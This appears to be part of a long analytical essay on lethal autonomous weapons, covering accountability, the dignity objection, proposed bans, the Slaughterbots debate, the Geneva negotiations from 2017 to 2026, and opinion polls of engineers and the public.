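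Holding the commander responsible fails when the launch and the attack are too far apart. Human Rights Watch argued that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack. The law requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military gain, and both depend on the situation when the weapon strikes. In the farm road case, the commander made that judgment two hours before the strike, relying on a programmer's prediction of how the software would behave. A court that blames him for the children's deaths may be punishing him for bad luck, but if it doesn't blame him, nobody is held responsible.

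A legislature could narrow the accountability gap by making it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon without being able to reasonably foresee what it will attack. Prosecutors could then hold commanders responsible for their own recklessness without having to assign guilt to the machine. Such a law would push armies towards short searches of small areas, and an army might resist it for that reason.

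Military lawyers disagreed about how much the lack of accountability mattered. In a lecture recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell described the views of two of them. Christopher Ford, a US Army major, expected autonomous weapons to follow the rules on targeting better than people do. He conceded that nobody can hold a robot accountable, and suggested making a human "in or near the loop" jointly liable with it. Amos Guiora, who had long served as a lawyer in the Israeli military, wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons because of the accountability problem, but would have exempted Israel's Iron Dome missile defences.

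Ford's suggestion could easily lead to the wrong person being punished. In the farm road case, the human nearest to the loop was the operator, who was probably the least to blame. She had launched a working drone and then lost contact with it.

Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch professor of ethics and technology, told the same audience that the old idea of responsibility was too crude. It suits one man punching another on the nose. Modern harm often comes from groups of people who each leave something undone and together hurt somebody far away, much later. Nobody had tested the drone on pipes, told the commander that its trials took place in a desert, or checked whether the farmers were back. An inquiry could establish these failures, as the British one did for the Tornado, and the army could correct them. But a criminal court looking for one person with a guilty mind might still acquit everyone.

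### Whether a machine wrongs the person it kills

Human Rights Watch also argued that a machine cannot respect the dignity of the people it kills, because it does not understand the value of a life or what its loss means. The Vatican's delegate had told the Geneva talks that decisions to kill require compassion and insight, which he thought no one could program. Sparrow extended the concern to enemy soldiers. In a passage that O'Connell quoted, he wrote that if the main aim were to spare non-combatants, a machine would only have to tell targets apart better than people do. He thought the deeper issue was whether using such machines is compatible with respect for "the humanity of our enemies".

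Testing this claim requires setting errors aside. Suppose an enemy sentry is awake, armed and a lawful target, with no civilians nearby. A sniper could shoot him, or a machine could fire the same bullet at the same moment. If he is wronged only when the machine fires, the difference must lie in how the decision was made.

But shells and mines don't deliberate either. A gun crew firing at map coordinates may never see the men it kills, and few people think a shell violates a soldier's dignity more than a bullet does. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that a person decided to shell that place at that time. That answer doesn't work for a mine, which kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier buried it.

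Most countries have given up anti-personnel mines, but they seem to have done so more to protect civilians than because the mines kill without deliberation. The US Navy engineer John Canning observed in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* that the problem with these mines is that they stay lethal for decades and endanger the civilians who live among them. Anti-tank mines also kill without deliberation, yet they have provoked much less opposition. The rejection of anti-personnel mines may therefore support the dignity argument less than it first appears to.

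People who kill don't always respect their victims either, as the Army's survey from Iraq suggests. A sniper may hate the sentry or feel nothing at all. But he can still change his mind and spare the man, even if no rule requires it. A machine will do that only if somebody has programmed it to. The sniper's ability to change his mind gives the sentry a small chance of survival, but it doesn't explain what the sentry loses when a machine kills him in place of a sniper who would have fired without hesitating.

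In its strict form, the dignity argument rests on an intuition that some people feel strongly and others do not share, and no trial or accident record could settle the disagreement. It is more persuasive as an objection to a whole way of fighting, in which a government can kill thousands of people without anyone having to think about any one of them, which is close to what worried Selva.

### Taking values to war

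Selva's appeal to the law of war depends partly on what machines can do, so it would no longer be convincing if Arkin's careful robot ever worked. Selva's appeal to American values would still apply, because a country can require its officers to make these decisions in person for the same reason it wants a judge to pass sentence. It wants a human being to have considered the matter and to live with the result.

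Values can support either side. Somebody who values civilian lives should want the machine if it kills fewer civilians, and somebody who values soldiers' lives should want it if it keeps them out of danger. Selva did not explain why making the decision in person should outweigh those lives, or how close to the shot the decision has to be. Carter also wanted human involvement but thought orders given in advance could provide it.

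Senator Peters had put the usual objection to Selva, that America's adversaries often don't share its scruples. Those scruples may put America at a disadvantage, but that doesn't make them mistaken. Armies are supposed to spare prisoners even when guarding them is a burden and the enemy shoots its captives. Selva's principle is little hindrance when there is time for a person to approve a shot. It would be disastrous if it applied to every missile flying at a warship, but he spoke only of taking human life, and he was enthusiastic about machines that fight other machines.

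### Canning's rule

Canning, a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, had tried to turn that distinction into a design rule in 2006. He wanted to use large numbers of armed robots, but he said that requiring a human to approve each shot effectively "welded" an operator to every machine, which severely hurt performance and drove up costs. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men".

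He compared a weapon to a bow and arrow, and its user to the archer. A robot could attack the bow or the arrow by itself, but a human would have to decide about the archer. An encounter was meant to go roughly like this:

1. The robot's sensors find a weapon and identify it.
2. The robot tells the enemy, perhaps through a powerful loudspeaker, that it is about to destroy his weapon.
3. If he stays, the robot can use a non-lethal device to drive him away from it.
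4. The robot destroys the weapon. If the enemy is still using it, he may die too.

When commanders wanted to kill a particular person, an operator would take over by turning what Canning called a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy.

The rule works well for an incoming missile or an empty aircraft on a runway, but it is much less useful against a tank with four people inside. Even if the robot is aiming at the tank, the missile that destroys it will probably kill the crew, and a loudspeaker warning is unlikely to get them out in time. Canning accepted that people might still die "as a secondary consequence" of an attack on the weapon. One of his precedents was CAPTOR, a Navy mine that ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, which might have had a hundred people aboard.

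The crew of a tank are usually lawful targets, so their deaths need not break the law. But if a machine's decision to kill offends a person's dignity, it is hard to see why being inside a tank would change that. The rule doesn't close the responsibility gap either. The drone on the farm road was following it, since it was searching for machine guns and had classified an object as one.

A rifle in a soldier's hands is even harder to target, because he is holding it against his chest and almost anything powerful enough to destroy it will hit him. The robot also has to work out who is holding the rifle. He could be a policeman, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a soldier holding it over his head to surrender it. The robot cannot tell which by recognising the rifle. The warning may help if he hears it, understands the language and has time to obey, but a deaf man who keeps hold of his gun because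 he did not hear it has not chosen to fight.

Canning quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations American forces could target the gun or the person holding it, and "legally there's no difference". Canning took this as support for his plan, because the robot could lawfully aim at the gun. It also means that aiming at the gun gives the person holding it no extra legal protection. In the same slides, Canning suggested that a robot under attack should "kill the source" of the fire, because hostile intent was already clear. If the source is a man with a rifle, the robot would be targeting the man and not just his weapon.

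The rule has become more useful as more weapons operate without crews. When an uncrewed interceptor rams an uncrewed attack drone, one machine is attacking another, as Canning had in mind.

In November 2026, according to Anews, the Red Cross took a similar position, urging states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover a robot that hunts foot soldiers. A weapon that targets a tank and kills its crew is harder to classify, because the word "directly" seems to exempt it from the ban and leave it subject only to the restrictions.

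### What engineers owe

The programmer on the farm road would probably never face a court, but he might still ask himself whether he should have taken the job. In March 2013, Noel Sharkey appealed to engineers in *Say no to killer robots*, published in the British trade magazine The Engineer, because they knew machines' limits in judging whom to kill. In *A call for engineers to stop autonomous killing machines now*, Sharkey (2013) added that some engineers might not realise their work could end up in an autonomous weapon.

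Sharkey asked engineers to demand a treaty and sign his committee's call for a ban. The headline, which the magazine chose, sounds like a call to refuse the work. Refusal goes further, since an engineer can sign a petition and keep his job. Some researchers did go further. O'Connell mentioned an April 2018 report that AI researchers around the world would stop working with a South Korean university that had a joint project with a weapons maker, unless the university promised to keep meaningful human control in its military AI.

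Several readers of The Engineer thought a technical magazine was the wrong place for such a discussion. Its features editor disagreed in *Architecture and morality*. He found Churchill's view that scientists should be "on tap, not on top" patronising, and asked who could understand a weapon better than the people who built it. He also cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Feynman thought the scientists should have stopped once Germany was beaten, but they had carried on because they were enjoying the problem.

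Churchill's view has a democratic defence, though, because voters can remove a government that buys the wrong weapons but cannot remove an engineer. Knowing how a drone recognises a truck doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk a country should run in its defence. If the few people able to build something all refuse, they have overruled an elected government on a matter of life and death. The Pentagon made a similar complaint when Anthropic set limits on its products. The editor himself acknowledged that many people think the bomb shortened the war and saved millions of lives.

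This argument is strong against sabotage, which some people suspect Werner Heisenberg committed while leading Germany's atomic bomb project. It is weaker against an engineer who openly resigns, because the government can hire somebody else. Elected governments have authority over policy, but in peacetime that doesn't normally oblige a particular citizen to build weapons. Refusing is easier for a professor than for someone with a mortgage and one large employer in town, so a right to refuse would mean little without protection from dismissal.

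Refusing to work on autonomous weapons can also leave the work to less scrupulous people. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, a reply to the researchers' 2015 letter, argued that researchers should work on these weapons partly to make them behave more ethically. That is a reasonable hope if their employers listen. An engineer who stays should at least make sure the army knows about the risks he sees, for instance that nobody has tested the software on a truck full of pipes, because a government cannot weigh risks it doesn't know about.

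## Would a ban work?

A treaty binds every country that joins it, unlike an engineer's personal refusal to build autonomous weapons. But some people who disliked the weapons doubted the case for a ban. In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) shared the unease behind the AI researchers' letter of 2015 but criticised its argument in detail. (Tessier worked at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory.) They found the letter's idea of an autonomous weapon obscure. The letter had borrowed the Pentagon's definition but left out the sentence that includes weapons with a human supervisor. They also disliked the phrase "killer robot", since nobody calls a missile that kills someone a killer missile.

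### The choices in 2017

Governments had four broad choices. Take a drone that searches for enemy soldiers and attacks them by itself:

| Policy | What it would have meant for the drone |
|---|---|
| Pre-emptive treaty ban | No country in the treaty may develop, make or use it |
| Moratorium | Laboratories may work on it, but armies may not use it yet |
| National rules under existing law | Each government sets its own conditions, such as testing and senior approval |
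| No new limits | An army may use it unless the law of war already forbids that |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to finish negotiating a ban by the end of 2019, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the Geneva talks. Ronald Arkin wanted a moratorium instead, and told *Communications of the ACM* that he would rather judge weapons one by one than ban them all. Several governments also supported a moratorium, but as a stopgap until they could get a ban, whereas Arkin hoped to find out whether a ban was needed.

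The United States preferred national rules. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reported its argument that US policy already told military personnel what they had to do. National rules are quick to write and easy to adapt. But a government can waive its own rules, and the Pentagon's directive did not restrain Russia. Doug Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told The Cipher Brief that America should support the UN's effort but that "self-preservation has to trump diplomacy".

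Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University who had done research connected with Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, saw little point in new limits. In Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) he argued that treaties are useful only "among the honorable" and that new weapons should be countered with newer ones. His example was Bashar al-Assad, who killed Syrians with chemical weapons despite the treaty against them. Assad's attacks show that a ban can fail to stop a determined dictator, but the treaty may still be useful, because most armies might otherwise have kept such weapons too.

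Some proposals fell in between. France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, neither legally binding. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, wanted to regulate sophisticated automatic weapons and ban only those that can learn and change their own sub-goals once deployed. Under her proposal, a drone with fixed software that recognises faces could escape the ban even if it were hunting people, because it learns nothing in flight.

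### Ten million weapons in three lorries

Toby Walsh argued for a ban mainly because he expected an arms race without one. In *Beware the Killer Robots* (2017), he added that nobody knew how to build a robot that can't be hacked, so terrorists and rogue states would obtain the weapons and remove the safeguards. He overstated how far the race had gone when he wrote that the Pentagon had an $18 billion programme to develop weapons, most of them autonomous. SIPRI's survey that spring had found only a few dozen systems that could attack by themselves, most of them defensive.

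Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried more about how many weapons a few people could launch. A million guns need a million people to fire them, but three people could program and launch a million autonomous weapons. In remarks quoted by the blog TYWKIWDBI (2017), he reckoned that about three million small weapons would fit in one lorry, so three lorries could bring roughly ten million to New York. If only 5% or 10% found a target, that would be 500,000 to a million people. He thought such weapons could be two or three years away.

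In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh also pointed out that such weapons could kill thousands anonymously. This matters because states mostly deter each other by threatening to retaliate, which they can't do without knowing who attacked them.

Despots might like the weapons because they worry that their own soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Robert Bunker, who taught at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, told The Cipher Brief to think of "machine mercenaries that you don't have to pay for their loyalty".

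Terrorists don't sign treaties, and a despot may not either. The case for a ban is that they would have trouble making ten million weapons themselves but could buy or steal them if the big arms companies were already making them, so a treaty that stopped the companies would cut off the supply. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) explained that he was not trying to ban all military AI, some of which could help detect surprise attacks. He also thought scientists had some obligation to help the people who defend them.

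### What an inspector would see

Ulrike Franke, who researched drones at Oxford, doubted that states would agree on either a ban or weaker arms control. She told Winter (2017), in *'Killer robots' pose a moral dilemma*, that arms control depends on counting weapons, as with nuclear missiles, and that nobody can count autonomous ones. She said that without a strict definition of an autonomous weapon, "there is no way to identify it by just looking at it".

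Imagine an inspector in a warehouse with 1,000 small drones. Each has a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises people. Half send a picture to an operator and wait for approval, while the other half look identical but attack without approval. The inspector could ask to read the code, but the owner would probably refuse, because a rival who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can learn to fool it. Even if he agreed, he could install a different version after she left.

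Two of the experts who spoke in Geneva in November 2017 disagreed with Franke and thought states could verify a ban with industry's help, much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons. Chemical inspectors visit factories that governments have declared and look for substances that shouldn't be there. Autonomous weapons contain no equivalent substance, but the makers of motors, cameras and explosives could report orders for a million units. A factory that makes a million small armed drones is also much easier to find than software.

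Such reporting would have addressed Russell's fear better than Sharkey's. It might have detected the three lorries, but never a single gun turret with an extra setting in its software. It would be much less useful now, because Ukraine alone makes millions of piloted attack drones a year. An inspector would find the factories but would still have to work out what the drones' software does.

Ryan Gariepy proposed keeping a reliable record of every lethal action, which would help investigators after a suspicious strike. This would only work if the army that carried out the strike handed over the record without falsifying it.

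The other obstacle to a ban was the weapons' usefulness. Michael Horowitz, then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Winter that the more useful a weapon is to armies, the harder it is to ban. He added that states won't agree to a ban if they don't know what it covers. But the military's own experts disagreed about how useful full autonomy would be. Brian Hall, a retired colonel who analysed autonomy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in July 2017 that the advantage would come from "augmenting human decision making, not replacing it". If he was right, armies would lose little by giving up fully autonomous weapons.

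Some opponents thought it was too late for a ban. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* describes a 2015 article by the technology journalist Evan Ackerman, who argued that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving. He thought the useful question was whether they would do better than armed humans. But even if some people would build them anyway, it doesn't follow that a ban would make no difference, because a dozen home-made drones are a very different problem from a million factory-made ones.

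### The blinding-laser precedent

The campaigners' best precedent was the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers that CCW members agreed in 1995, after an expert group like the one on autonomous weapons had done the preparatory work. Walsh noted that hospitals now use lasers to repair eyes, but that arms companies will not sell lasers for blinding people and that none will be found on a battlefield.

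A ban can work even when the same technology is widely sold, if it covers a narrow enough use. Lasers were already common in civilian life, and armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons allowed these uses and banned only lasers designed to blind people permanently.

The laser protocol also weakens the objection about inspection, because it has held without inspectors. But states could do without them partly because cheating would be visible. If an army used blinding lasers, many soldiers would arrive at hospitals with the same unusual injury. Cheating would be harder to detect with autonomous weapons, because a drone strike leaves the same crater whether the drone or its pilot chose the target.

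Horowitz's objection is the strongest one to using the blinding-laser ban as a precedent. An army loses very little by giving up blinding lasers, because it can still shoot the enemy. If it gives up autonomous weapons, it may lose drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, and it has no way to check that its rivals have given them up too. It therefore risks the worst outcome in the payoff tables for the arms race, which is to disarm while its rivals do not.

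The ban on blinding lasers also offers little evidence that a ban could prevent the mass production Russell feared. Nobody was about to make these lasers by the million, so the ban never had to close a large industry. It would have been a closer precedent for autonomous weapons in 2017 than it is now.

A treaty could be as narrow as the protocol on blinding lasers, banning only weapons that select people as targets and still allowing missile defences and anti-radar weapons. Armies would give up less, so more of them might agree. Inspectors would still have to examine software, but investigators would have a clearer question to ask after an attack.

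### Slaughterbots

On 12 November 2017, the day before the Geneva meeting opened, Russell and the Future of Life Institute released an eight-minute film called *Slaughterbots*. In the opening scene, a company executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone with a camera, facial recognition and a small shaped charge. It flies up to a dummy's forehead and fires. He tells the audience that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city and that nuclear weapons are obsolete. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists.

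Russell appears at the end and says the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". He wanted people to picture something more realistic than the Terminator. Delegates in Geneva saw the film that month, and it soon had more than two million views online.

On 22 December, Paul Scharre published a rebuttal to the film *Slaughterbots* in IEEE Spectrum. His think tank, CNAS, posted the opening on its site as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote, but he thought it failed miserably as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, quoted by Mind Matters, which he called "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful": that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there is no effective defence, that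 governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

In January 2018, Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied that weapons which need no individual supervision are "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction", because a few people can launch any number of them. Long extracts from their reply survive in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). Nearly nine years later, each side has proved right about some things.

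In their reply, Russell and his colleagues pointed to the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that was designed to kill people. It was already in mass production and had a launcher for firing several, but it still needed an operator and a radio link. They expected production to "ramp up dramatically" once a single operator could launch thousands.

They were right about the quantity but got the order of events wrong. Ukraine mass-produced drones before full autonomy arrived, because a drone that destroys an armoured vehicle is good value even if someone has to steer it. *Drones* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) judged that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes between ten and a hundred times cheaper.

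Scharre doubted that governments would build such drones as weapons of mass destruction, and so far he has mostly been right. Armies have bought them to attack soldiers, vehicles and supply lines. The reply correctly warned that they could easily be turned on civilians. Russian pilots have hunted civilians with small drones around Kherson. They did this without autonomy, which would let fewer people attack more victims.

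The film's characters say that nobody can defend against the drones. Scharre called this a "farce". American agencies were working on ways to shoot down, jam, fry, hack and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Larger drones in the film get past barriers by blowing holes in walls, but Scharre answered that defenders could use several layers.

The reply compared this confidence with Britain's confidence during the Blitz. The British had every reason to find a defence, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. If that figure is the share of sorties stopped, the British stopped no more than 600.

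Scharre was right that defences exist. In Ukraine, jamming and interceptor drones stop many attacks, and both armies have hung nets over roads, a defence similar to chicken wire. But nobody has defences that meet the reply's standard of being cheap, effective and able to protect a wide area. A net over a road doesn't protect a city, and jamming does little against a drone that needs no radio link. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* quotes an expert who expects drones and defences to keep overtaking each other, with no lasting advantage for either. A writer in Lawfare was gloomier. He thought he could fit a slaughterbot's computer into a package the size of a sugar cube, and he considered our ability to defend against such weapons limited.

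Russell and his colleagues thought the drones would probably be cheaper than AK-47s. They noted that Islamic State's 2015 budget was about $2 billion, probably enough to buy millions of the weapons if they were available on the black market. At $500 each, for example, the group could buy four million, but only by spending its entire budget on them.

The war in Ukraine suggests that terrorists may not need the black market. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes how soldiers turn a Mavic, an ordinary camera drone, into a bomber by strapping on a 3D-printed harness with a light sensor. The operator releases the bomb by switching on the drone's own lamp. Shops sell similar kits for dropping fishing bait. This supports Scharre's concession that nobody can keep crude versions of the technology from terrorists. It makes his assurance about military-grade weapons less comforting,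 but it also weakens the case for a ban, which wouldn't apply to fishing kits.

The reply cited an American test in 2016 in which three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. The drones were unarmed, but Russell and his colleagues doubted that anyone would need so many just for reconnaissance. They argued that a terrorist group can't recruit thousands of pilots, but autonomy would let small groups launch coordinated attacks on a scale that only states could manage.

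Events so far have supported Scharre on this point. Some experts in The Cipher Brief's later article were baffled that terrorists had not yet carried out the kind of armed drone attack the experts feared. A state carried out the attack that most resembles Russell's lorry scenario. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases. By Ukraine's account, the attack took a year and a half to prepare and each drone had its own pilot. If software can replace those pilots, a much smaller group could try something similar, so the reply may yet prove right.

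The film's tiny drones have also become more feasible. In 2018 a Swiss government centre tested a three-gram charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the necessary technology now exists, and points to fist-sized airframes and to the Russian V2U, a semi-autonomous weapon that can track people. However, nine years have passed since Russell estimated two or three, and armies have not built such drones in large numbers.

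Scharre wasn't sure a ban would even cover the weapons in the film, because they were fairly discriminating in whom they attacked. Drones that hunt a particular student are attacking someone a person chose, so they would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. If the attackers tell the drones to kill anyone in a certain uniform, the software selects the targets. A treaty that banned only the second use would leave the assassinations in the film to the ordinary law against murder. This point deserved a better answer than it got. The reply said that calling bans ineffective or counterproductive was "inconsistent with the historical record", but the laser ban, at least, is only modest evidence for that claim.

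### Geneva, November 2017

The CCW's expert group met from 13 to 17 November, after the cancelled session in August. Brazil owed most of the convention's unpaid contributions, having paid nothing since 2010. It then paid, and called for a ban at the Geneva meeting.

Eighty-six countries attended the meeting, along with the Red Cross, UN researchers, several academics and about three dozen campaigners. In the opening debate, Brazil and Iraq joined the 19 states that already backed a ban, and Uganda followed that Thursday, bringing the total to 22. The 22 states included none of the twelve countries in SIPRI's survey of military autonomy. DeepMind's representative, Sean Legassick, said his company also supported a ban because war is too unpredictable for any weapon to operate without human control.

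The United States and Britain opposed a ban because they thought it was too early, while Israel called the weapons futuristic and wanted to move slowly. According to Wareham, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States strongly opposed discussing even a political agreement. When the chair asked what should happen next, China, Japan, Latvia and South Korea joined Russia and the United States in opposing any action at that stage. Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, urged states to start negotiating new law. Nearly everyone who spoke accepted that people should keep some form of control over weapons.

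The states agreed to meet for another ten days in 2018. They would try to describe the weapons under discussion, study the human's role in using them, and consider possible responses "without prejudging policy outcomes". The chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, said he shared the general disappointment. The group had to adopt its reports by consensus, so any country could block a treaty.

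### Geneva, November 2026

Countries repeatedly used their power to block binding rules. At the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others refused such rules and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance and that the United States preferred a non-binding text clarifying existing law.

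The next Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, produced a little more. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. After talking through the final night, the conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts may recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters, "The path to or possibility to have a legally binding instrument is still open," according to Anews.

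Russia led the resistance. It maintains that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Existing law does apply to them, since it forbids attacking civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't settle how much control a person must keep, and it can leave nobody to punish when a machine goes wrong. Russia also objected to the European Union and campaign groups taking part, and accused the EU of politicising the talks, which delayed their start. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately.

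They had a higher opinion of the Americans, who looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either, and it proposed spending five years on the work. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian, adds that at an earlier session the American and Russian delegations had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets picked by AI before a strike.

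Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop AI weapons, also opposed binding law and favoured a political agreement. This was still a small shift for Britain, which in 2017 had opposed even discussing such an agreement. China's stated position changed more. It had opposed any action in 2017, but now joined Ukraine, Iran and many European countries in saying it supported a new protocol or was ready to. Such statements commit a country to little while Russia is blocking the protocol.

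Support for new law has grown since 2017, when 22 states backed it. More than 100 countries asked for it at the conference, and in October 163 states had voted in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument. An instrument could permit the weapons with restrictions, so not all 163 states necessarily support a ban. The conference's president said the experts would work out which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

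Campaigners were angry that states had settled for more talks. Max Tegmark complained that they were discussing the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree a treaty in 15 months when they want to.

Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions gave up on reaching consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and wrote their own treaties. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"* notes that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and quicker, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out of it. If supporters of a ban stay in the CCW, any one of its 128 members can block whatever the experts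 produce in 2028.

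## What polls of engineers, officers and researchers show

No known survey is representative of the people who designed, bought, tested or commanded military technology in 2017, so it is unknown how many of them agreed with Selva and how many with Kendall. The founders' letter had 116 signatures, but it doesn't show how many people declined to sign.

The closest evidence comes from polls of magazine readers, officer cadets, AI researchers and software engineers. Most of it dates from a few years before or after 2017, and much of it concerns a slightly different question.

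### Two reader polls with opposite results

In March 2013 The Engineer ran a poll alongside Noel Sharkey's appeal to engineers. ICRAC, the committee Sharkey chaired, reported in *Engineers strongly favour a total ban on killer robots* that 76% voted for a total ban on developing the weapons. Another 14% would let machines handle the logistics of an attack as long as people selected the targets. Only 3% sided with Ronald Arkin, who wanted a moratorium, and the remaining 7% chose one of two other options. ICRAC did not give the number of votes. A later poll in the magazine, *Are we seeing the last generation of manned military aircraft?*, drew 477 votes. If the 2013 poll drew about as many, some 14 people sided with Arkin.

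In 2020 Airforce Technology asked its readers, "Should fully-autonomous armed aerial drones be banned?" 8,000 people (60%) voted no and 5,410 (40%) voted yes.

Readers chose whether to vote in both polls, so neither result shows what the whole readership thought, let alone engineers in general. An evenly split readership would still have produced the 76% result in The Engineer's 2013 poll if supporters of a ban were about three times as likely to vote as everyone else, and an article urging engineers to demand a ban could well have that effect. The larger number of votes in 2020 doesn't solve this problem, because the margin of error of about one percentage point for 13,410 people applies only to a random sample.

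The two polls also differed in audience and wording. The Engineer covers engineering of all kinds, while Airforce Technology covers military aviation, and some of its readers presumably build, sell or fly the aircraft in question. ICRAC's summary of the 2013 poll uses the term "killer robots", whereas the 2020 question described a type of aircraft and didn't mention killing.

The choice of answers matters as well. A yes-or-no question has no place for someone who wants a human to select the targets but doesn't want a treaty. That can't explain the whole gap, because only 24% of voters in 2013 chose something other than a total ban. But The Engineer's own readers gave very different answers when it offered them different options in March 2019, after the US Army announced an upgrade to a system that helps gunners aim. The Engineer's *Last week's poll* has the result:

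| Poll | For a ban | For human control | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, as ICRAC reported it | 76% | 14% (humans select the targets) | 3% moratorium, 7% two other options |
| 2019, in The Engineer | 21% blanket ban, 13% ban on use but not research | 45% ("a human finger on every trigger") | 21% none of the above |
| 2020, in Airforce Technology | 40% | Not offered | 60% against a ban |

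Support for a ban in 2019 was 21%, or 34% if a ban that allows research is counted. A rule that requires a human finger on every trigger would also exclude fully autonomous weapons. Including respondents who chose that rule, 79% picked an answer that would keep such weapons out of use, close to the 76% in 2013. Engineers' views may therefore have changed very little, even though the headline figure fell by more than half. The 2019 poll also had no answer for people who wanted the weapons, so they could only choose "none of the above".

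In June 2018, The Engineer polled its readers on AI in weapons in *Should artificial intelligence be used as part of weapons systems?* One commenter called it "a terrible poll" because none of the options let him support military AI under meaningful human control.

### The public as a yardstick

Polls of the general public are much better, and they give some idea of the ordinary level of opposition. In January 2017 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 23 countries about using autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch reports that 56% were opposed, 24% were not opposed and 19% were unsure. When Ipsos asked again in 26 countries in December 2018, 61% were opposed.

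The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the second poll through Human Rights Watch. It is less clear who paid for the first. Galliott and Wyatt's study of Australian officer cadets, *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), says the campaign commissioned both, but Ipsos' own release on the 2017 poll, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, names no client.

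That release also shows why a profession's views might differ from the public's even if the work changed no one's opinions. Support in the United States was 34% overall, but 45% among men and 23% among women. A group that was 90% male and otherwise thought like the American public would have been about 43% in favour. Armies and engineering firms employ far more men than women, so somewhat higher support there would not by itself show that expertise makes people more comfortable with the weapons.

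Public opinion also depends on what people hear about the weapons. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study in which Michael Horowitz found that 48% of Americans initially opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition fell to 27% when people were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. Defence technologists often hear such claims at work, and some of the claims are true.

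The label seems to matter less. In May 2013 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter compared responses to "stopping killer robots" and "banning fully autonomous weapons". In the university's release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), she reported no significant difference. Galliott and Wyatt still thought her questions leading and emotive. Both claims could be right, because two emotive phrases can produce the same result.

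ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Of those polled, 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21% favoured deployment. 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans.

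### Officer cadets

Active and former members of the military were among the groups most opposed to the weapons in Carpenter's survey, according to Future Timeline's summary, *New survey shows widespread opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). A sample of 1,000 adults contains few of them, however, so this is only a hint that soldiers like the weapons less than civilians do.

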